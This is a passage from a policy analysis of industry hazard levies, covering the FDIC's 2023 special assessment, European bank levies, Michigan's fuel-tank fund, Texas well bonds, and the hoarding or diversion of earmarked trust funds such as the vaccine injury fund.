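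The levy fell almost entirely on big banks. Under the proposed version, groups with more than $50 billion in assets would have paid over 95 percent of it, according to the Wisconsin Bankers Association. This made some sense, because banks with many uninsured deposits had the most to lose if the panic had spread. But the rate was flat, so a well-run bank paid the same as a badly run one with equal uninsured deposits. The levy also could not charge the two banks whose failures caused the loss, because they no longer existed.

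The FDIC used figures from before the failures, so banks couldn't reduce their bills by moving deposits afterwards, but they could still correct their reports. *FDIC Finalizes Special Assessment*, from Bank Reg Blog, noted that banks' revisions had shrunk the total base and helped push the quarterly rate up from 3.13 to 3.36 basis points. The FDIC then reviewed the accuracy of the reports, and later amendments increased the base again. The revisions may have been honest corrections, but they show that even a closely regulated industry can struggle to agree on a simple number once a charge depends on it.

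The FDIC's estimate of the cost that banks had to repay also kept changing. It rose from $15.8 billion to $16.3 billion in the final rule and then to $19.2 billion, before falling to $16.7 billion by September 2025. According to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), the agency lowered the last quarterly rate to 2.97 basis points to avoid collecting too much. It also promised to credit banks for any excess, partly because it was still in court with Silicon Valley Bank's former parent over a $1.71 billion claim.

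First Republic Bank also failed in 2023, at an estimated cost of $13 billion. The government did not use the exception for First Republic, according to Politico Pro's *How big banks would pay for SVB and Signature failures*. The special assessment therefore did not cover the loss, which stayed with the ordinary insurance fund.

### Collecting before or after a failure

Governments faced the same choice about timing after the 2008 crisis, when they wanted banks to help pay for resolution, the process of winding up or rescuing a failing bank without wrecking the financial system. Germany put the money from its new bank levy into a resolution fund, while Britain did not tie its levy to any particular spending. The European Union later required all its members to raise levies for resolution, and most of the money raised in the euro area now goes into a shared Single Resolution Fund. Every US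 budget proposal from 2010 included a comparable levy, but Congress had not passed it by 2015. American law instead requires surviving banks to pay for losses like those of March 2023 after they occur.

The FDIC has argued for collecting in advance, because charging banks only after a failure can cause costly delays and weaken confidence in the banking system. It also considers advance payment fairer, because a bank that later fails will have paid something towards the cost, whereas a charge imposed afterwards falls entirely on the survivors. A charge can reward a bank for taking fewer risks only if the bank pays it while it is taking risks.

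If the government collects a levy after a loss, it does not have to guess the size of the loss, businesses keep their money until it is needed, and there is no large balance for politicians to fight over. But the surviving businesses may have to pay when they are weak themselves. The FDIC expected the 2023 special assessment to cost the banks that paid it an average of 20.4 percent of one quarter's income. Healthy banks could absorb this, and the FDIC eased the burden by spreading the payments over two years. The money to cover a much larger loss would be harder to collect in a general banking crisis.

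The 2023 rescue used both methods. The FDIC already had a large fund, so it could protect depositors at once and wait until June 2024 to start collecting the special assessment. The rescue could not have stopped a panic if the FDIC had needed to collect that money first. Reactor owners have no such fund behind their retrospective premiums.

### What banks did when governments taxed borrowing

The best evidence on how banks respond to levies comes from Europe, where 14 of the EU's 27 members introduced bank levies between 2009 and 2012, at different times and rates. Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2015), in *Can taxes tame the banks?*, studied more than 2,700 banks from 2004 to 2012. They left out three countries whose levies did not tax borrowing, and compared how banks changed after a levy with how banks of similar size changed elsewhere.

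Most of these levies charged banks for what they had borrowed, excluding insured deposits. This made debt more expensive, so the economists expected banks to rely more on equity. But they also expected the extra equity to give banks room to buy riskier assets and earn more, because international rules require a bank to hold more capital if its assets are riskier.

Both things happened. On average, a levy raised equity by 1.3 percentage points of total assets. It also raised the average risk weight, the regulators' measure of how risky a bank's assets are, by about 4 points. A simplified bank with €100 of assets and roughly the average starting values shows how these combine:

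| | Equity | Risk-weighted assets | Equity as share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | €9.0 | €64 | 14.1% |
| More equity, same assets | €10.3 | €64 | 16.1% |
| More equity, riskier assets | €10.3 | €68 | 15.1% |

The bank ends up safer, but the riskier assets cancel about half of the improvement. In the actual data, the official capital ratio rose by about 0.9 percentage points.

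Risk weights are a poor measure of risk on their own because banks can manipulate them, so Devereux and colleagues also tried other measures. Share prices became less volatile at the roughly 120 listed banks, which suggests lower overall risk, but loan losses rose, which suggests riskier lending. The levies did not noticeably reduce banks' total lending, and equity ratios rose mainly because banks added equity, not because they shrank.

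The overall improvement is less certain than the shift towards riskier assets. Southern European countries suffered most in the debt crisis of those years, which could distort comparisons between countries with and without levies. When the economists compared only banks in the same region of Europe, the levies still increased both banks' equity and the riskiness of their assets, but the two effects cancelled out completely.

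The levies also worked worst at banks with less capital, where they mattered most. The study split banks at the middle of the 2008 range of capital ratios. Banks that already had plenty of capital became safer in most of the tests. For banks with less capital, nearly all signs of improvement disappeared once the economists added further controls, and loan losses increased. The abstract of the later journal version of *Can taxes tame the banks?* is worded slightly more cautiously, concluding that "any reduction in total risk" was concentrated among banks that posed little or no threat to financial stability.

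These results are evidence against levies that measure only one kind of risk, but weaker evidence against the FDIC's scorecard, which also covers a bank's assets. Devereux and colleagues recommended charging for both borrowing and asset risk, and EU reforms were already moving in that direction.

More recent work supports the distinction. *The bank leverage response to tax shield changes* (de Vries and Ward, 2026) used tax changes in advanced economies from 1870 to 2020 to study the tax advantage of debt over equity. When that advantage grew by one percentage point, bank capital ratios fell by 0.25 to 0.8 points. The study was not about levies, but it is good evidence that banks change how they fund themselves when the relative cost of debt and equity changes. *The Intricacies of Taxing Banks* (Boot and De Vries, 2026) argues from theory that a levy on debt does not discourage risky investments,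 because a bank keeps the gains untaxed when those investments succeed.

American banks also responded when the FDIC changed the base of its levy in 2011. Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire, in a study for the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) cited by Garnett and colleagues, found that American banks, especially large ones, replaced some of their less stable borrowing with domestic deposits. The American branches of foreign banks, which the change did not affect, made no such shift. This comparison makes it more likely that the new base caused the shift, although Congress was changing many other banking rules at the time. But the study shows a response to what the FDIC charged for, not to the different rates it charged safe and risky banks.

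### What risk pricing needs

The FDIC can estimate risk mainly because so many banks have failed. For its 2016 formula for small banks, it used hundreds of failures from the 2008 financial crisis and earlier ones. It tested the formula by scoring how well it ranked banks by risk. A score of 1 means every bank that failed had ranked as riskier than every bank that survived, and 0 means the ranking was no better than chance. For predictions made in 2006, the old method scored 0.35 and the new one 0.70. By 2009, when many banks were visibly in trouble, both scored above 0.9.

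The test makes the new formula look better than it is, because the FDIC built the formula using data from the same crisis. It still shows how much harder it is to find dangerous banks in good times, when a premium could do the most to change their behaviour. The old method was also at a disadvantage because the FDIC had designed it to predict worse ratings from supervisors rather than failures, since so few banks failed in the years before 2006.

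Large banks are a harder case, because few of them failed even in the crisis. The FDIC had its own experts rank the large banks by risk at the end of 2009, then chose measures that would have predicted this ranking. When applied to 2006 data, the new measures predicted the ranking more than twice as well as the old ones. But this mainly shows that the scorecard reproduces the experts' judgment, with the benefit of hindsight. The FDIC therefore has the weakest evidence about the banks whose failure would cost the most, a problem that reactor insurers share.

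Pricing also depends on good information about each firm. Banks report their finances every quarter in a standard form, and supervisors, some of them funded by the banks they oversee, can inspect the books on site. In 1992, when designing its first risk-based system, the FDIC concluded that supervisors' judgments were generally a better guide to risk than published accounts alone. By 2009 it had found that ratings from supervisors and credit agencies often failed to keep up as large banks deteriorated, so it added financial ratios to the formula for those banks. Pricing a levy for an industry without comparable accounts, inspections or a long record of failures would involve much more guesswork, which is a difficulty for AI proposals modelled on the FDIC's formula.

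## Did flat levies make industries safer, or only pay for cleanup?

Flat levies have mostly just raised money. The taxes on crude oil and chemicals were too small to cut output by much, and no firm could lower its rate by being careful. The evidence that charges can make firms act more safely comes mainly from taxes on waste itself and from rules that required firms to buy insurance or post bonds against harm they might cause.

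### How big were the charges?

A flat levy can reduce harm by raising a product's price, so that customers buy less of it. How much less depends on the levy's share of the price and on the product's price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The table assumes that customers pay the whole levy and that the elasticity is 1, so sales fall by the same percentage as the price rises. The oil and electricity prices are round numbers for illustration.

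| Charge | Rate | Price before the charge | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both federal taxes on crude oil, as planned for 2026 | 27 cents a barrel | $70 | 0.4% |
| Nuclear waste fee | 0.1 cents a kilowatt-hour | 10 cents | 1.0% |
| Tax on ethylene, 1982 | $4.87 a ton | $360 | 1.4% |
| Tax on xylene, 1991 | $10.13 a ton | $236 | 4.3% |

An elasticity of 1 is a high estimate for most of these products. Economists usually find that demand for oil responds much less than that, and EPA's consultants thought demand for many chemical feedstocks hardly changed with price. If the elasticity of demand for oil is 0.3, the two taxes would reduce sales by about 0.1 percent. Such a small effect would be very hard to detect, because the price of crude oil often moves by more than 27 cents in a day. A single producer might lose a larger share of its sales than the market as a whole, but most of those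 lost sales would go to competitors that handle the same hazardous materials.

As with the two chemical plants described earlier, a flat levy gives owners no reason to pay for precautions, so harm falls only as much as output does.

### Taxes closer to the harm

A tax on waste gives a firm more ways to lower its bill. It can use less of the hazardous material, recycle it or choose a disposal method with a lower tax. By 1989, 30 American states taxed hazardous waste. Sigman (1992), in *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Generation and Disposal*, studied how these taxes affected factories that used chlorinated solvents to clean metal. Using plants' reports to EPA for 1987 to 1989, Sigman found that the taxes slightly reduced solvent waste and made plants less likely to send it to landfills and other land disposal sites, as opposed to incinerating or treating it.

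The published version, *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Waste Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1996), added another year of data and concluded that the amount of waste might be quite sensitive to the cost of incineration. The taxes could still have had only a small effect if they added little to the total cost of disposal, so a higher tax might have reduced waste more.

But a change in reported waste is not always an improvement. The plants supplied the figures themselves, so illegally dumped waste would probably look like waste that was never produced. *Taxing Hazardous Waste* (Sigman, 2003), a later review, concluded that the state taxes had affected how firms managed their waste but may not have made society better off.

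The 1989 tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which was higher for more harmful chemicals, may also have changed manufacturers' behavior, since they cut production below the legal limits. But the government was also phasing out these chemicals, so manufacturers and their customers had good reason to switch to substitutes early even without a tax. The fall in production does not show how much each policy contributed.

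### Leaking fuel tanks

Underground fuel tanks allow a more direct comparison between flat and risk-based funding. Before 1990, nearly all were bare steel, which corrodes, and leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water. In 1988, the EPA required filling stations and other tank owners to show they could pay for leaks. They could buy at least $1 million of insurance or join a state fund with similar cover. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up funds.

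A typical fund charged owners $100 a year for each tank and got most of its money from a tax of about 1 cent a gallon on motor fuel. Neither charge depended on the age or condition of an owner's tanks. If a tank leaked, the fund paid for the cleanup and for damage to other people's property, bills that would otherwise have given owners a reason to prevent leaks.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which had set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

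Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One company's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10 to 20 percent to the price.

Suppose a station has three 25-year-old single-walled tanks that each cost $1,380 a year to insure. New single-walled tanks would cost $284 each to insure, saving the owner about $3,300 a year. Yin and colleagues estimated that making the $100,000 replacement a year early would cost the owner about $2,700 extra, so the owner would save money by replacing the tanks now. Under a state fund, the owner would pay the same fee for old and new tanks and would save nothing by replacing them early.

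Leaks became less common in all three states, but they fell the most in Michigan:

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, or 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculated that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, saving about $400 million in cleanup costs.

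This estimate depends on the method of comparison, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites instead of 2.6. On that basis, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks. That is still a large number, and far more than the taxes on crude oil could have prevented by reducing sales.

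The pattern of Michigan's decline in leaks also suggests that premiums mattered. About half of its extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout the study. In Michigan, these sites reduced their number of tanks by 16 percent, while the number in Illinois hardly changed. The number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed about the same at the Michigan sites but rose by 31 percent at the Illinois sites. The other half came from sites that closed. The share of sites that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but the Michigan sites that closed had leaked more often.

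One objection is that private insurance may have discouraged owners from reporting leaks, since a leak raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues thought this was unlikely, though they had no firm data on unreported leaks. Owners faced fines of up to $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of sites each year in both Michigan and Illinois. Buyers also usually tested the ground before a sale.

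Owners may also have hurried to report old leaks before the Michigan fund closed, which would have made the earlier period look worse. The economists left 1995 out of their main comparison, but the legislature voted in 1994 to close the fund, so some of these reports could have come in that year.

A more basic problem is that only one state, Michigan, switched. Even with about 236,000 tanks, the study can't rule out the effect of some other change there at about the same time. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the test in the nine states that later closed their own funds. The switch also ended a subsidy and introduced risk-based premiums at the same time, so owners might have removed some tanks even if private insurers had charged everyone the same high price. The study is therefore better evidence against cheap, flat-rate cover than against flat levies in general.

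### Texas makes drillers post bonds

Insurance may be especially useful for small firms. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines do not give small firms that own tanks enough reason to be careful, because these firms can escape the fines by going bankrupt. Texas had the same problem with oil and gas companies that abandoned their wells. The state often had to plug these orphan wells, which can pollute groundwater.

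A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas operator to post a bond, a letter of credit, or cash, according to the Senate Research Center's *H.B. 942* (2003). By 2004, operators could post a bond of $2 per foot of well depth, or $10,000 for a 5,000-foot well, according to the House Research Organization. The size of that bond did not depend on the operator's safety record, but its price could. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that insurers considered a driller's record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

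*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the effects of Texas's bonding rule by studying how it was phased in. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of similar firms that did not yet need them.

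Many small firms left the industry. The new rule raised the share of operators leaving that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10 percent, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Among the smallest fifth of operators, which each earned less than about $27,000 a year, 28 percent left. The rule had little effect on departures among the largest fifth. It also reduced oil and gas output by about 5 percent among the smallest four-fifths of operators. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

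Environmental damage also fell. The number of wells orphaned by departing firms dropped from about 16 a month to about 3, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 24 percent. Small drillers accounted for this improvement, while the rate at large drillers hardly changed. That fits the theory of judgment-proof firms, because the large companies already had enough money at stake to worry about liability.

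Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by about 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, but this result is less certain. Boomhower had only statewide totals, and so could not tell whether small firms caused the improvement. The "after" period also begins when the law passed in June 2001, nine months before any firm had to comply, although some firms may have prepared early. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51 percent, with a margin of error from about 5 to 97 percent.

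Other explanations for the changes in Texas seem weaker. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on small firms' output in the years before and after the new rule took effect. The other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. Comparisons with Louisiana produced similar estimates for departures and orphan wells, so a national shock is an unlikely cause.

The rule worked partly by driving firms out. As Shavell had warned about asset requirements, this is a loss if those firms could have operated safely. Boomhower thought some of the production Texas lost may have done society more harm than good. But not every firm that left was necessarily dangerous, since even a careful small firm might have struggled to afford a bond.

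The bonds also didn't end the problem of abandoned wells. Texas had about 18,000 orphan wells in 2002, 7,000 in 2010 and 9,715 in August 2015, according to the law firm GDHM's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by January 2026 more than 11,000 were waiting for the state to plug them. These totals don't measure the bonds' effect, because they also depend on how many wells the state plugs.

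Companies can still weaken a bonding rule by selling old wells to firms with less to lose, as coal companies have done with old mines. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that wells earning little revenue were especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms. After changing hands, wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged. The data came from California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

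### Levy or liability?

Most hazard levies operate alongside liability, so a new levy may have contributed little to any safety improvement that follows it. Superfund combined the two, and its federal rules applied nationwide, which makes it hard to find a comparison group.

Many states passed their own "mini-Superfund" laws, only some of which imposed strict liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared states and found that strict liability made accidental releases of pollution less frequent and less severe. This is evidence that liability can change conduct without any change in the federal tax.

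The finding depends on how one accounts for states' reasons for choosing strict liability. States with many spills might be more likely to adopt it, which would make the policy look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. In an earlier version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, strict liability appeared to make spills less serious only after Alberini and Austin included the states' choices in their model. Correcting for those choices makes sense, but the result relies more on the model's assumptions than Boomhower's comparison of licence dates does.

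Alberini and Austin also found signs that strict liability shifted risk to smaller firms. These firms were associated with more releases in states with strict liability, perhaps because larger companies had handed them the riskier work. A company could reduce its own liability this way without making the work safer. Requiring small firms to carry insurance or post bonds can make this less attractive.

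The causes of the decline in tanker oil spills in US waters after 1990 are even harder to separate. The Oil Pollution Act of that year increased shipowners' liability and required them to show that they could pay. It also required double hulls on new tankers and phased out most single-hulled ones. Stricter liability gave shipowners an immediate reason to be careful, while double hulls reduced the risk of rupture gradually, as new ships replaced old ones. Comparing spills before and after 1990 is not enough to determine how much each change helped.

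The oil spill tax is the least likely explanation, because it was the same for every kind of tanker and was not in force between 1995 and early 2006.

### The case for flat levies

A flat levy is still a sensible way to raise money. The government can collect it from relatively few firms, as it did with the Superfund tax on feedstocks. Tax officials only have to know how many tons a firm has sold or used, so they don't need to inspect its plants or predict its accidents.

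A flat levy is also harder to manipulate than a charge based on estimated risk, because a firm cannot lower its bill by disputing a safety score or making its operations look safer on paper. Firms can still exploit gaps in what the levy covers, as the exemption for oil-sands crude shows, but Congress can close them by rewording the law.

A government is honest about a flat levy if it presents the levy only as a way to raise money, as EPA did with the Superfund fee. The levy can pay for old damage, or for harm that nobody can trace, without the government claiming that it makes the industry safer.

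Flat levies are more dangerous when paying them also protects firms from liability. A chemical company that pays the Superfund tax can still owe the full cost of cleaning up its own waste, so it keeps most of its incentive to be careful. Before 1995, a Michigan tank owner paid a small fee and could pass most of the cost of a leak to the state. To get both money and safety, a government can use a flat levy to cover harm that no firm can be made to pay for, and require each firm to carry insurance or post a bond against the harm it may cause.

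## Why are earmarked funds hoarded, diverted or allowed to lapse?

A flat levy pays for cleanup only as long as the government keeps collecting it and spends the money on its stated purpose. American governments have often failed to do one or the other. They have hoarded the money by collecting it and not spending it, as happened with the nuclear waste fee. They have also diverted money to other purposes, and levies have lapsed because legislators did not renew the authority to collect them.

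### What a federal trust fund holds

When firms pay a levy into a federal trust fund, the Treasury spends any cash the fund doesn't immediately need on the government's other bills. In exchange, the fund receives Treasury securities, which are promises to repay the money with interest. The White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget, explains that these securities are assets of the agency that runs the programme and debts of the Treasury. They therefore cancel out in the government's overall accounts.

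The fund has a real legal claim on the Treasury, but the Treasury must tax, borrow or cut other spending to honour it. The balance is also less secure than money in a private trust, because Congress can change the levy and the fund's purpose.

Suppose a new levy raises $1 billion in its first year and the government spends $100 million of it on cleanup. The Treasury then pays 4 percent interest on the rest, and some years later Congress spends another $500 million:

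| Event | Fund's balance | Federal deficit that year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms pay the levy | Up $1,000 million | Down $1,000 million |
| Government spends on cleanup | Down $100 million | Up $100 million |
| Treasury pays interest | Up $36 million | No change |
| Congress later spends more on cleanup | Down $500 million | Up $500 million |

In the first year, the unspent $900 million lowers the reported deficit. (Budget estimators would count a smaller reduction, because they assume an excise tax reduces income and payroll taxes by a quarter of what it raises.) When Congress spends the money on cleanup, the deficit rises, even though firms paid for the work years earlier.

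The effect on the overall deficit is too small to explain much hoarding. The 2025 deficit was almost $1.8 trillion, about 2,000 times the $900 million in the example. The rules for individual spending bills probably matter more. Agencies need an appropriation to spend the balance of most hazard funds, and Congress limits its total appropriations each year. Cleanup money counts towards that limit, but the levy's receipts do not raise it. A committee that wants to spend another $100 million from the fund may therefore have to cut $100 million from parks or research, which it can avoid by leaving the balance unspent.

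Hoarding is sometimes useful. The Congressional Research Service found some evidence that trust fund surpluses reduce the government's deficit and increase public saving. If so, future taxpayers inherit less debt and can more easily afford the cleanup. But if a surplus leads Congress to spend more on other programmes, the money is in effect diverted without a vote to divert it.

### The vaccine injury fund

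The Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund pays people harmed by routine vaccines. Congress created the programme in 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market. Injured people must generally claim from the fund before they can sue. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented, so the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25 a dose, according to *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* by HRSA, the health agency that runs the programme.

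By September 1999, the US vaccine injury fund had received $1.37 billion in tax and spent only $347 million, according to GAO's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2000). With interest, it held $1.46 billion, enough for more than 23 years at the rate it was then spending. Two older vaccines accounted for 88 percent of injury payments, and doctors were already switching to safer ones. But the tax was not based on an estimate of risk, so it did not fall as the expected harm fell.

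Manufacturers wanted a lower tax, parents' groups wanted the programme to accept more claims, and some health officials wanted money for safety research. Under the budget rules of the time, Congress had to offset the cost of any tax cut or any increase in automatic spending, so the easiest choice was to let the balance grow.

The balance of the federal vaccine injury compensation fund reached $4.66 billion in September 2025, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. But the government is no longer just saving the tax revenue. The fund paid out $314 million that year and took in only $131 million in tax. Interest and refunds covered the difference.

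Despite this balance, the programme limits some payments and decides claims slowly. It pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and a fixed $250,000 for a death, although there is no cap on the total award, which can also include medical costs and lost wages (HRSA, 2025). Congress has not raised either amount since the programme began in 1988. Each would now have to be more than $650,000 to keep up with consumer prices.

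The law also allows only eight special masters, the court officers who decide the claims. New petitions averaged 466 a year from 2005 to 2014 and 1,238 from 2015 to 2025. By the end of that period, about 3,600 petitions were undecided, almost three years' worth of new filings. A bill to add special masters and raise the payment limits stalled in an earlier Congress. The *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (Doggett, 2026) proposes a new version.

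In the programme's early years, a shortage of staff held up claims even though the fund had plenty of money. The government could pay successful claimants automatically, but the agencies needed appropriations to hire people to process the claims. In 1991 there was a backlog of 3,641 cases, and the court decided only 588 that year. Over the next three years, the appropriation from the fund covered only about half the staff the Justice Department needed, and the department had to pay for the rest from its own budget.

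### Mine cleanup money and miners' health

In the best-known federal diversion, Congress ordered the government in 1992 to use some of the interest on the abandoned mine fund to help pay for the health care of "orphan" retirees. Coal companies had promised union miners health care in retirement, but many of the companies later went out of business, leaving these retirees with no employer to pay for it.

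The transfers started in fiscal year 1996 and totaled $193 million by the end of 1999, according to OSMRE's *Summary Status of Abandoned Mine Reclamation Funding Since 1978*. In 2001 the health plans received $182 million, but the mine fund earned only $103 million in interest that year, so some of the money presumably came from interest saved earlier. In 2004 the main plan covered 17,394 miners whose employers no longer existed.

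Congress later extended the support to two more union health plans and added payments from general revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Benefits for Retired United Mine Workers of America Members* put the yearly limit on these payments at $490 million. The interest provided only $6 million in 2023, according to OSMRE's *Payments to States and Tribes and UMWA Transfers FY2023 FY2025*, and the agency expected about the same in 2025.

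There is a good case for these transfers. Failed coal companies had left others to pay for their retirees' health care, just as they had for the damaged land, and it was reasonable to charge the coal companies still operating. Congress approved the arrangement openly, and the health plans received only the interest on the fees.

But the fund earned interest only on money that the government had not yet spent on old mines. Faster cleanup would have left less interest for retirees' health care, so the retirees' supporters had a reason to prefer a large balance. At one time the law required companies to pay a special fee to keep the health transfers going if the ordinary coal fee expired. By 2022, $1.6 billion had gone to miners' plans, enough to cover about 14 percent of the cleanup that was still unfunded.

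### A raid in Michigan

Michigan stopped accepting new claims from tank owners in 1995 but kept charging its fee of seven-eighths of a cent on each gallon of fuel. In 2004 legislators put the revenue, a little over $50 million a year, into a new Refined Petroleum Fund. The cleanup portion was mainly for leaks that no owner could be made to fix.

In 2007 Michigan needed money to balance its budget. According to *Refined Petroleum Fund* (Wild, 2015), a briefing for Michigan legislators, the state moved $70 million from that fund into another environmental fund with looser rules and used it to make payments on state bonds. General revenue would otherwise have covered those payments, so the transfer freed $70 million for the state to spend on anything.

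Other money was diverted too. State auditors reported in 2013 that only $164 million of the fund's $381 million had gone on tank cleanup and its administration, according to Bridge Michigan. Bond payments took $157 million, other environmental programmes $32 million and fuel inspections $27 million. Bridge Michigan counted all three as diversions, a total of $216 million. That is slightly too high, because the fund was allowed to pay for certain inspections. But the total also seems to leave out the $70 million transfer, since the regular bond payments that Wild lists add up to about $158 million, which accounts for the auditors' whole bond figure.

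The environment department said it had followed the legislature's orders during a budget crisis. According to the Associated Press' *Audit Questions Use Of Michigan Petroleum Tax* (2013), the state treasury argued that Michigan law generally allowed it to use any revenue to pay debt, and that the bonds had paid for environmental projects. These are fair answers to a charge of illegality but a less convincing defence of the policy, because Michigan still had about 9,200 leaking tanks.

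A broader defence of diversion is that elected legislators should be able to move money to where it does the most good. If a levy deters harm, it does so regardless of how the government spends the revenue. This argument is stronger for a pollution tax than for the nuclear waste fee, which paid for a specific service, or for Michigan's flat fuel fee.

### Why levies lapse

If a levy has an end date, its supporters have to pass a new law to renew it, while its opponents only have to prevent a vote. The payers are usually few and know what the levy costs them. The people who would benefit are harder to organise, because nobody knows which fishermen will need the oil spill fund until there is a spill.

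This helps explain why the Superfund taxes lapsed for more than 25 years and why the oil spill tax has lapsed repeatedly. Hoarding can also make a lapse easier to defend, as happened with the oil spill fund, which had a large balance.

Michigan's fee survived because organised groups wanted the money. Legislators extended it several times while using its revenue to balance the budget, then removed its end date in 2014. Tank owners also hoped to claim from the fund again. The president of the Michigan Petroleum Association, whose members sold the taxed fuel, sat on the advisory board that recommended making the fee permanent.

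### Ways to protect the money

Governments have tried several protections, each of which leaves a gap:

| Protection | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending without a yearly vote | Superfund taxes since 2021 | EPA can spend the receipts, but Congress cut its other funding |
| Off-budget status | Social Security | Separate from the regular budget, but the Treasury still borrows any surplus |
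| Separate corporation | FDIC | It can pay depositors at once, but Congress barred it from charging most banks for ten years |
| Trusts held by third parties | Reactor decommissioning | Owners can pay for work without a vote in Congress |
| Automatic rate adjustment | Superfund's petroleum tax | The rate rises with inflation, but Congress can still repeal the tax |

The 2021 infrastructure law tried to prevent hoarding of Superfund taxes by letting EPA spend each year's receipts in the following year without waiting for an appropriation. EPA got the money, but Congress then cut regular funding, so much of the tax money only replaced what was lost.

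Automatic spending can still be cut. Some grants from the abandoned mine fund no longer need a yearly vote, but OSMRE expected across-the-board cuts to reduce the $108 million due in 2025 by $6.2 million.

The vaccine fund has an unusual safeguard against diversion. Under the U.S. Code, if the government spends any of the fund's money on something the law doesn't allow, no more tax money can enter the fund. This discourages unauthorized spending, but Congress could still change the list of permitted uses.

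In 2012, the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, a panel of experts and former officials, proposed a separate federal corporation solely to dispose of nuclear waste, with direct access to the fees. Congress has not created it. The commission also suggested that, in the meantime, utilities should pay the government only what Congress appropriated each year and put the rest of the fee in outside trusts. This would have kept unspent fees from accumulating in the Treasury, but increased the reported deficit by up to $750 million a year.

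Outside trusts protect the money best of the five, since the government can't borrow it or count it as income. They suit reactors because each trust has an identifiable owner and plant. A fund for abandoned mines or future oil spills has no such owner, so someone would have to decide who controls the trust and which claims it pays.

Michigan chose a public authority with its own board. Since fiscal year 2016, the first $20 million of the fuel fee each year has gone into a separate fund that reimburses tank owners for cleaning up newer leaks. According to *Petroleum Cleanup* (Scott, 2024), this arrangement was still in place in 2024. But by 2018 the new fund had built up about $69 million, more than three years' revenue. Reisner (2018), who ran the authority, surveyed other states' funds partly to have alternative uses ready in case the legislature or governor tried to divert the balance.

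## Does funding the regulator give an industry a hold over it?

Some hazard levies fund the regulator instead of cleanup or compensation. American reactor owners cover most of the cost of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), drug companies pay for many reviews of new medicines, and New York is about to charge AI developers for the office that will oversee them. Such fees can give an industry influence over its regulator. The danger is greatest when a firm can take its fees to a different regulator and its current one relies heavily on them.

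### Why charge the industry?

Fees spare taxpayers the cost of supervising a private business. Fee revenue can also grow with the industry, so a regulator can hire more specialists when it has more applications to review. It is often more stable than a yearly appropriation, though a regulator may still need Congress's permission to spend it.

A regulator that fears losing a payer may go easy on it. If the fees expire every few years, the industry can ask for quicker or lighter reviews in return for supporting the fees' renewal. An agency that bills for its time may also start to treat applicants as customers and neglect inspections that nobody has asked for.

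### What reactor owners pay

The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded activities. In its fee rule for fiscal year 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) divided the budget as follows:

| Part of the budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Excluded activities, which taxpayers cover | $152.6 million |
| Hourly fees for specific work | $188.2 million |
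| Annual fees | $630.6 million |
| Total | $971.5 million |

The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding and billing adjustments. The industry therefore pays about 84 percent. The exclusions include international work, some homeland security work, fee exemptions for non-profit universities and the cost of preparing to regulate advanced reactors.

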